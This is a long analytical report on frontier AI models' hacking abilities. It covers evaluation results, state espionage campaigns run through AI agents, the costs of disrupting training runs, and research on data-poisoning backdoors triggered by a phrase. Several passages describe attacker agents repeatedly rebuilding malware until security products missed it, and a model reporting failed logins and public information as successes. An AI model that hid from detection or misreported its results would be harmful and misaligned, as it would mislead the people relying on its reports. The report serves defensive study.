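A simulated network is still artificial, even if its designers plant no route through it. Irregular, a company that tests models and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation, also set challenges that used current commercial software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model solved 86 of these 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
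|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra found several flaws that were new to the evaluators, some in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular is reporting them to the makers. These findings are stronger evidence of hacking ability than any puzzle score, because nobody planted the flaws and the model could not have memorised the answers.

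Irregular sorted the real systems by predicted difficulty, but both models did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Human judgement of difficulty seems to be a poor guide to what a model can do, so it would be risky for a planner to assume that a particular target is safe.

Irregular also found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's support for the "Critical" rating, which also refers to hardened targets. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy follows many good security practices, but it is a small network that no one monitors.

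### The rate of change

Researchers can also measure progress by how long a human would need to do the tasks that models complete. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and found that this time rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026, The Decoder reported. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months from 2024.

AISI's estimates of doubling time have also shortened. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave eight months for some abilities. By February, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, its estimate for cyber tasks was 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

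These figures depend heavily on how much computation the tester pays for. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's token limit from two million to ten million, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A state can afford far more computation than a typical evaluator, so published scores probably understate what a state could get from the same model.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how long a country can keep an AI hacking ability to itself. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

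In July, AISI had estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on puzzles, but on cyber ranges it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. The July and October estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between those months.

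OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If Epoch's lag holds, anyone could download an equivalent model by May or June 2027. That lead is shorter than one budget year, and one of Cyber Command's 90-day trials would use up almost half of it before the command had trained anyone to use the tool in operations.

A state that always has the newest closed model keeps its lead, because closed models keep improving while open models catch up, but it loses sole use of any particular ability once open models have it too. Early access to unreleased models would lengthen the lead, and theft of weights would shorten it. Chinese laboratories may also have private models that are better than the ones they publish, which would make the gap between the United States and China smaller than the gap between closed and open models. Some gains can outlast the lead, because an intruder who enters a network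 during a six-month lead may still be there a year later.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that progress in open models had settled the dispute over restricting Mythos Preview, because nobody could keep such abilities to well-meaning users for long. "Moot" is too strong, because the six-month lag, which AISI describes as preparation time, is long enough to repair many systems if their owners start early.

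AISI estimated that a long run through a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money. The lower price is more useful to someone who wants to try thousands of weak targets than to a military that needs to break into one strong target.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

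Public scores also exclude unreleased models. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing such models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies told the US government before announcing the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

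The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Official statements differed on how serious the encryption flaws are. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). These statements could both be true if, for example, only a state had the resources to exploit the flaws. Johnson (2026),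 in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent. Outsiders can't judge how serious the flaws are without knowing which algorithms are weak.

Such a weakness could be more useful to an intelligence agency than success on any cyber range. An intruder has to find a way into each network separately, but a mathematical weakness applies wherever people use the same algorithm, perhaps including in messages the agency intercepted and stored years ago. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and as far as anyone knows, it learned of these weaknesses before rivals did. It has urged a rapid switch, which encourages foreign governments to protect themselves too. This suggests it feared for American systems more than it valued a secret advantage,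 although it could still use the weaknesses against anyone slow to switch.

### From a test score to a military operation

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details but started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. Gaining that foothold is often the slowest part of an operation, so the mistake removed some of the most useful information the test could have given. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

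Irregular's evasion scores are a reason for caution, because evasion hardly improved from one model to the next while almost everything else did. A military that wants to stay inside a network for months, as Volt Typhoon did, needs to evade detection. If an operation needed five evasions in a row, each with an independent 52 per cent chance of success, it would go unnoticed less than 4 per cent of the time. This is a rough illustration, because a real attacker can wait or try another route, and Irregular had only 22 short tasks across all three types.

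Military planners also need to know their target. The models had no internet access during the Zero Energy test, so they solved it with what they found inside. An air defence network may contain rare equipment with no public manuals, and somebody has to learn which computer controls the radar a commander wants switched off. Stuxnet depended on this kind of reconnaissance. A model can read stolen documents quickly, but only once someone has collected them. However, the original research that AISI observed suggests that models can work out a good deal about an unfamiliar system once they are in it.

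Reliability also means something different in war, because a commander may have only one chance, at a set hour, while a criminal with a 60 per cent success rate can move on to the next victim. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of its median time, which is too much variation to schedule an air raid around. The commander also has to keep the effect within the chosen target. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in several security tests last summer, models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real systems, mostly by basic means. If expert evaluators struggled to contain a model on their own test systems, a military would find it harder in an enemy's network.

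Other features of the tests lead them to understate what a state could do. The evaluators let the models work alone, whereas a military would pair them with experienced operators and existing intelligence. NCSC analysts expected AI to help skilled groups find unknown flaws if they can adapt models or build their own, a description that fits the leading cyber powers. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) acknowledges more generally that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use.

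The tests are therefore strong evidence that a state could use AI to find weaknesses and move through a poorly monitored network faster and more cheaply than before. They are much weaker evidence that it could produce a precise effect on schedule against a defended military target.

### Attackers and defenders with the same models

Defenders can use these models too, and they have the advantage of knowing their own systems. Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform for faults, and found and fixed several real ones. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three broad uses: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response.

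But Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes somebody else's computer. A hospital that lets an agent change its network risks shutting down a ward, so its staff will want to test each change first. The Army's demand for a kill switch and reversible commands reflects the same worry.

Security fixes also take time to reach users, and AI has made that delay more dangerous. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. An attacker can now use a published fix to locate the flaw and a cheap open model to exploit it before most people have the update.

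The balance between fixes and attacks appears to have shifted during the autumn. In late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though none used new weaknesses. The NCSC's response to Zero Energy, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

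For now AI probably helps attackers more than defenders, mainly because many organisations are slow to fix flaws they already know about. A well-staffed AI laboratory or military command could reverse that on its own networks by using the best models before attackers do and fixing the flaws it finds within days. This would be much harder for a whole country, because even if a government with a six-month lead can find many of the flaws in the country's systems, private owners have to fix most of them, and a rival needs only a few that they have missed.

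## What recorded state operations show

In the operations recorded so far, states have used AI mostly for spying. These records are evidence of actual use, whereas tests show what a model can do on a network built for the purpose. Companies and governments have published several detailed accounts of state-linked groups using AI agents to steal information. They have published much less about AI in sabotage or in cyberattacks that accompany military force.

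The evidence varies a lot in quality. AI use counts as documented when someone who saw traces of the AI's work, such as a model's logs, has published details. It counts as claimed when an official or company asserts it without publishing evidence, and as assumed when people only infer it, for example from an attacker's known interest in AI.

### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a hacking campaign run through Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running software. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which the company published that November, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic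 confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one in six targets if that means five.

Human operators chose the targets. AI agents then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen logins and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of what to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. A human was strictly in the loop, but those few minutes left little time to check the model's work.

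The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures effort and is weak evidence of results. Anthropic based it on the pace and volume of activity, so hundreds of failed password attempts would count towards it. The model's reports also listed logins that didn't work as successes and public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors are mostly a nuisance in spying, but a commander who relies on a model's false report that a radar is disabled could lose aircraft.

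Security researchers outside the company were sceptical of the report. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks, and did not explain why it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The hackers also relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, which raises the question of how much the AI added. These gaps are good reasons to treat the details with caution, but they cast less doubt on whether the campaign took place, because Anthropic notified the affected organisations and the authorities, who could have contradicted it. The use of AI is documented, though only in Anthropic's own records, whereas the link to Beijing is the company's assertion.

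### What later reports add

In February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft first reported jointly on state hackers' use of AI, the hackers were mainly using chatbots to research targets, translate texts and fix code. By May 2026, Google's threat analysts described "industrial-scale" use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found that the method of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

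Anthropic's most detailed state case involves hackers it linked to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

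AI made that operation easier to sustain. Espionage groups often write their own malicious software and have to rewrite it once security products can detect it. This group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its tools, and rebuilt any that were detected until they passed. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders develop them.

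This seems to conflict with Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor. The most likely explanation is that the Russian group could test its tools in private as often as it liked before using them, which is easier than staying hidden in a monitored network. Microsoft's own report, published in July 2026, supports the part of Anthropic's account that covers how the group reached victims through hotel wifi.

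A Chinese case is harder to classify. Anthropic described a "sustained espionage operation" by Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha. They targeted roughly 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies, and one of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. Thirteen agents gathered public material, including US military publications, on a fixed schedule. This resembles the work of an intelligence service, but two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive cyber job at a Chinese security company, and every intrusion the operators carried out by hand was against a victim inside China. The published evidence doesn't show whether the group were contractors, trainees practising on domestic targets or ambitious students.

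These cases are exceptional, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that about 67 per cent of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data used AI to write malicious software, but only 6.5 per cent used it to help them move through a network they had already entered. The hackers in the September report's cyber cases also used Anthropic's ordinary models, and the company found no such activity on its Mythos or Fable models. The recorded operations therefore provide little evidence of what a state could do with the strongest models in the tests.

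In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) recounts the Israeli security firm Dream's findings on an attack against Taiwan in early July 2026. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream could not determine which model the attackers used. Victims rarely confirm such accounts, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had targeted government agencies. It did not say who was responsible and reported no disruption.

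### Venezuela and the war with Iran

The evidence on the two American military campaigns of 2026 is much poorer. In Venezuela, experts still dispute whether a cyberattack or the physical attacks cut the power during the January operation to seize Nicolás Maduro. To tell which, an investigator would need the grid's control records and the exact times of each district's power loss and each physical attack. Without that evidence, President Trump's claim of a cyberattack is possible but unproven.

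The officials' statements that Otto reported do not connect AI to the blackout in Venezuela, so its use in the cyber part of the operation is only assumed. Even proof of a cyberattack would not show that AI was used, since hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015, long before today's models existed. Rudd has confirmed that cyber operations played a role in Venezuela and that AI pilot projects have had operational effects, so it is reasonable to suspect that the two overlapped, perhaps in choosing targets or reading intercepted material.

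Less is public about cyber operations in the Iran war. Senator Wicker said that planners built cyber effects into the operation from the start. He chairs the committee that oversees the military, so his remark is good evidence that the United States used them, but not of what they did or whether AI helped. Nextgov, a news site on government technology, reported in October that officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at military bases. Such attacks would count as modest disruption, but the suspicion is not evidence that Iran used AI.

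The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic's September report includes cases tied to Iran and Yemen. That report also covers propaganda, surveillance and weapons software, so a case tied to Iran is not necessarily part of the cyber war.

| Operation | Who is blamed | AI use | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | A Chinese state group, by Anthropic | Documented | Theft from a handful of targets |
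| Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reported 2026 | A Russian state-linked group, by Anthropic | Documented | Theft of mail, designs and records |
| About 50 organisations, reported 2026 | Chinese speakers, sponsor unclear | Documented | Theft of personal data |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Nobody officially | Documented by Dream, confirmed by a ministry | Theft of personnel records |
| Venezuela, January 2026 | The United States, which confirms a cyber role | Assumed | Power cuts of disputed cause |
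| Iran war, 2026 | The United States, which confirms a cyber role | Assumed | Few public details |

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Britain's NCSC had predicted that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems missing security fixes. The "marked rise" it reported on 24 November fits that forecast. The agency traced the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs designed for security testing that let an AI model run an attack by itself. Martin reported that they work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but are noisy and so fairly easy to detect.

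The best-known autonomous penetration testing tool is ARTEX, which its developer released in the summer of 2026 and withdrew in October after reports of abuse, though copies still circulate. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. That number is not a count of attackers, because anyone can run the program, including the security testers it was meant for.

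Both criminals and states use the Artex tool. The FBI described the attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, as financially motivated. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an American software company, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*.

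The scale of the ConnectWise attack is uncertain. The FBI's alert of 13 November said it had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts further down the supply chain. Six days later, JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) carried a version in which the attack had "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. An attempted sign-in may fail, so the attack could be one of the largest state-linked AI intrusions of the year or a much smaller one.

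The warnings broadened in December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the FBI's new name for AI in general, not for a more powerful kind.) Konkel and DiMolfetta reported that AI had also played a part in recent intrusions into American and Canadian systems. According to InternetUA, NATO's Ellermann-Kingombe warned that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, once as long as years, could shrink to hours or minutes.

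British figures on hostile states can't simply be combined with these warnings, because they predate the autumn and don't show how many of the attackers used AI. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the NCSC now traces most nationally significant incidents to foreign governments. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a similar pattern among the more than 200 infrastructure incidents that the agency managed in the year to May 2026. Criminals may still be behind most of the new AI-aided incidents, even if states are behind most of the serious ones. Officials have not published a breakdown that would show whether this is the case.

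### What each reporter has reason to say

AI companies have the best view of how attackers use their models because they can read the logs, but they also have a commercial interest in what they report. Describing a model that does the work of a whole hacking team advertises its power, and describing how the company stopped the hackers advertises its safeguards. WDBO (2026) noted that Anthropic was planning its stock market listing when it published the September report. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results is more convincing because it does little for sales.

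Security firms sell protection and like to be the first to report a new threat. Dream called the July attack on Taiwan the first near-autonomous AI attack on a government, but the campaign Anthropic had described eight months earlier also targeted government agencies. Whether Dream was right depends on how one defines "near-autonomous".

Victims often prefer not to talk about an attack, and those who do can look better by blaming a foreign state or an unstoppable AI than by admitting to a weak password. This is some extra reason to believe the NCSC's finding that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

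Governments have mixed motives when they talk about cyber operations and threats. A president who credits a blackout to secret cyber skills impresses other adversaries, and a defence agency that warns of rising danger strengthens its case for funding. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), for instance, combines a forecast of AI-powered attacks on infrastructure with a call for urgent investment. The forecast may still be right, but it isn't evidence about past operations.

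Underreporting by some companies distorts the record more than exaggeration by others. According to Lee, Chinese AI developers do not report criminal use of their models. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, were the most common choice on ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. The most detailed public cases therefore involve American models, even though many attackers use Chinese ones. Mishcon de Reya says the more skilled groups may choose open models to avoid being watched. If so, the hackers in the published cases may be the less careful ones.

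### Why attribution is getting harder

Investigators used to suspect a state when a long campaign hit many victims with custom-made tools, because few others could afford the staff. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign of state involvement. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, media and think tanks with Claude's help. The hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw and took about 140,000 records, some of which revealed people's political opinions. A few years ago, investigators might well have suspected an intelligence service of such an attack.

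Shared tools remove another clue to who carried out an operation. If a defender finds traces of custom software that only one Russian group has ever used, they point to that group, whereas anyone who can download ARTEX could have left traces of it.

When attackers use stolen access to commercial models, the AI activity appears to come from the account's rightful owner. The hacktivist's campaign ran this way for a month. Greig reported that Amazon had found China-linked groups that used ARTEX to steal such access on a large scale and used the access to pay for further thefts. An attacker who runs an open model on private computers avoids the developer's logs. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign only because the hackers used Claude, and no company could have discovered it that way if they had used a downloaded model.

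Lee reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after they delegated reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5 could evidently still identify the groups, so using open models does not necessarily hide who the attackers are.

Other clues to an attacker's identity survive because AI does not replace the whole operation. Attackers still need servers, money and people, and people make mistakes. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains behind the scanning and relay systems of a Chinese contractor group that had operated since 2018. The group's employer counted the Ministry of State Security and the PLA among its clients. Motive also helps, since the NCSC judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from its 2026 annual review, that AI was unlikely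 to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. A group that steals Ukrainian diplomats' mail and the designs of drone parts still looks Russian, whichever model it uses. Motive helps less when several states want the same thing, however, and an attack that reaches its goal in three hours will be over long before anyone finishes this kind of analysis.

### Spying is well documented and destruction is not

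All four operations in the table were thefts. Evidence of AI in destructive operations is scarce and ambiguous. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reported that some of the attacks the NCSC had seen caused downtime. But noisy agents can overload a system by accident, so downtime alone doesn't show that the attackers intended to disrupt it, and the NCSC didn't attribute the downtime to any state.

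Some attackers came close to being able to cause physical or commercial damage. Anthropic reported that criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and that the Changsha group demonstrated it could change a retailer's live systems. Anthropic did not report that either group used these capabilities to cause damage.

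The public can suspect a cyberattack before there is evidence of one. In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic, large banks and some of the NSA's internal systems, just as the FBI issued its warning about ARTEX. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found that officials had not linked any of the outages to the tool, and that technical problems explained several of them.

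Destruction is likely to be rarer than theft because sabotage in peacetime risks retaliation, whereas states spy on each other constantly. Theft also leaves more room for failure, since an agent that fails against 25 targets and succeeds against five has still done well. Sabotage leaves far less room, so agents that are noisy and misreport their results are less suited to it.

But the public record may understate how far states have used AI in military attacks. A military that used AI to disable an enemy's air defences would have little reason to reveal it, and would probably run the model on its own classified computers, where no company's threat team could see it. Some of the recorded espionage may also have been preparation for other operations. Nobody has established why the agents in Taiwan targeted the energy companies. Anthropic found signs that the hackers in the 2025 campaign had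 passed their access to other teams for longer operations, but it did not report what those teams did.

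## What engineering measurements show about disrupting a training run

The best evidence on how much sabotage would set back an AI developer comes from accidents. Large training runs break down several times a day, and Meta, Google and the Chinese company ByteDance have published figures on how often this happens and how quickly they recover. Researchers have also studied errors that give no warning, caused by faulty chips or deliberately altered training data. These measurements show which kinds of disruption developers already handle easily and which they struggle to notice, but not whether a saboteur would succeed.

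### How often runs fail by accident

Failures used to take up a large part of a training run. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes an early run that should have taken about 25 days but took 57. Meta lost much less time when it trained Llama 3, its leading model of 2024, on about 16,000 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, or about one every three hours. The chips work in step, so a single failure could force the whole job to restart. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the time went on useful training. Software handled nearly all the failures, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

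Developers have since become better at recovering. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta job that spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training, running on about 32,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance reached 97 per cent over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

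Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models on its own chips in several data centres. Hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour, but *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports a loss of only tens of seconds each time. Training continued without the failed group of chips, at about 97 per cent of normal speed, until the group recovered. Waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

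| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | About 16,000 | 419 unexpected in 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, 2025 | 9,600 | No figure for this run alone | Up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5, 2025 | Several groups of 8,960 | Several an hour | 93.4% |
| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95–97% |
| Meta, 2026, older recovery method | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
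| Meta, 2026, newer recovery method | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

The percentages aren't quite comparable, because Google's 93.4 per cent is the share of time its chips spent computing, including repeated steps. About 4.5 per cent of the computed steps were repeats, so roughly 89 per cent of the time went to new work.

In Meta's two results for 100,000 GPUs, a newer recovery method almost doubles the useful training time at the same failure rate. With the older method, every chip stopped for about ten minutes after each failure, so the run would have lost more than half its time. The newer method restarts only the group containing the failed chip while the others continue, which cuts the stall to three minutes.

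Someone who merely crashed one of these runs would be adding one more interruption to a long list that its engineers already expect.

### Why a hidden error costs more than a stoppage

When a training run crashes, the developer loses all work since the last checkpoint, plus the time needed to find working machines and restart the software, according to Google's *What happens when one machine dies*. Wan and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of the interval between checkpoints in systems that save to remote storage. ByteDance's system saves after every step and slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. With that system, a crash destroys almost no work, and most of the lost time is spent restarting.

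Frequent checkpoints help much less with an error that nobody notices. Each new checkpoint contains the damage, so the developer has to go back to one from before the error began. If such a copy exists, the delay is roughly:

**delay = time before detection + investigation + restart**

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation. In this example, the developer discovers the problem 60 days into the run.

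| Invented case | Work lost | Investigation | Restart | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open outage | Almost none | 2 days | 1 day | 3 days |
| Hidden error, found after 20 days | 20 days | 8 days | 2 days | 30 days |
| Hidden error, found after 5 days | 5 days | 8 days | 2 days | 15 days |
| Hidden error, found after 20 days, with no sound checkpoint left | 60 days | 8 days | 2 days | 70 days |

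Finding the hidden error 15 days sooner cuts the delay from 30 days to 15. Keeping old checkpoints matters even more, because without one the developer has to repeat the whole run. A system that saves after every step but soon overwrites the old copies would protect very well against crashes but poorly against a slow, hidden error.

Hugging Face, a company that develops and hosts open AI models, had a similar accident. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a subtle bug in the software that divided the work among chips, and *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) gives the details. The model had processed a trillion tokens before its makers noticed it was performing worse than expected. The bug had been there from the start, so no checkpoint was sound and they had to restart the run.

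Some hidden bugs do less damage. According to ZenML, a software vendor that summarised OpenAI's account of training GPT-4.5, a bug in a widely used software library caused rare but persistent errors during the run, but OpenAI still finished the model.

Repeating lost training would be expensive, but a leading developer could afford it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's pre-training cost around $200 million. If a run at that price lasted 100 days (another invented number), repeating 20 days would cost about $40 million. In a close race, losing a month might be worse than losing the money. The developer could recover some of that time by adding chips, and could use idle chips for other work during the investigation.

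These estimates are based on accidents, which usually strike one machine or a small group at a time, whereas an attack might disable a whole data centre or the storage that holds the checkpoints. Wan and colleagues note that developers don't have enough spare machines to replace everything in a large job, so the recovery times above don't apply to that kind of loss. An investigation would probably also take longer if engineers suspected an intruder, because they would have to make sure the intruder was gone before restarting. The reliability papers have no figures for this extra delay.

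### Silent errors in hardware

Silent data corruption happens when a chip produces a wrong result without signalling a fault. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected such errors to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training to silent data corruption.

Silent faults are rare, but they take a disproportionate amount of work to track down. In a 32,000-GPU job, Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from silent corruption and other numerical errors to seven machines, and the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion weights had suddenly jumped to enormous values. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines behind one silent fault.

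Google can now find faulty chips in a few minutes instead of many hours. When a training step looks suspicious, its system immediately repeats the step and compares the results from each chip. During the Gemini 2.5 run, Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed real corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied what undetected corruption does to a model. They obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud company had kept out of service and trained the same model on each one and on a healthy machine. Everything else was identical, so any difference had to come from the hardware.

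The faults caused mostly small errors, changing the calculated adjustments to the weights by at most 5.1 per cent in any step. The training loss, the measure of error that engineers watch most closely, looked normal throughout pre-training, but the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine.

A model can perform just as well despite that drift in its weights. Ma and colleagues also used the machines to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular task. Most of the resulting models scored about as well as those from the healthy machine, and their answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data.

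One model fine-tuned on a faulty machine got every question wrong on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91 per cent, because its loss had jumped shortly before training ended. The same machine produced normal models for two other tests. Such serious damage was possible but rare, and any basic test would have revealed it.

These experiments used small models on single machines, so the results are hard to apply to a frontier run. The faulty machine did all the computing, whereas in a large run it would be one of thousands. But Wan and colleagues warn that one machine's wrong result can spread to all the others when they combine their work. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that faults starting in one place could make a model diverge permanently, though repeating the latest step limited the harm.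 The largest model in that study had 1.3 billion parameters, compared with Meta's two trillion.

Random faults are also an imperfect stand-in for sabotage, because a saboteur would try to cause more harm and could benefit from engineers' habit of blaming hardware.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data so that it learns something its developer did not intend. Researchers usually study backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

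Much of the recent concern about data poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size.

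Larger models did not need more poisoned documents. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as training sets grew. If the result holds for frontier models, the size of their training sets offers little protection against poisoning.

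This finding may not hold for much larger models, and Meta's two-trillion-parameter model was about 150 times larger than the biggest one in the study. A more complicated behaviour than producing gibberish might also need more examples. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. They did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive post-training.

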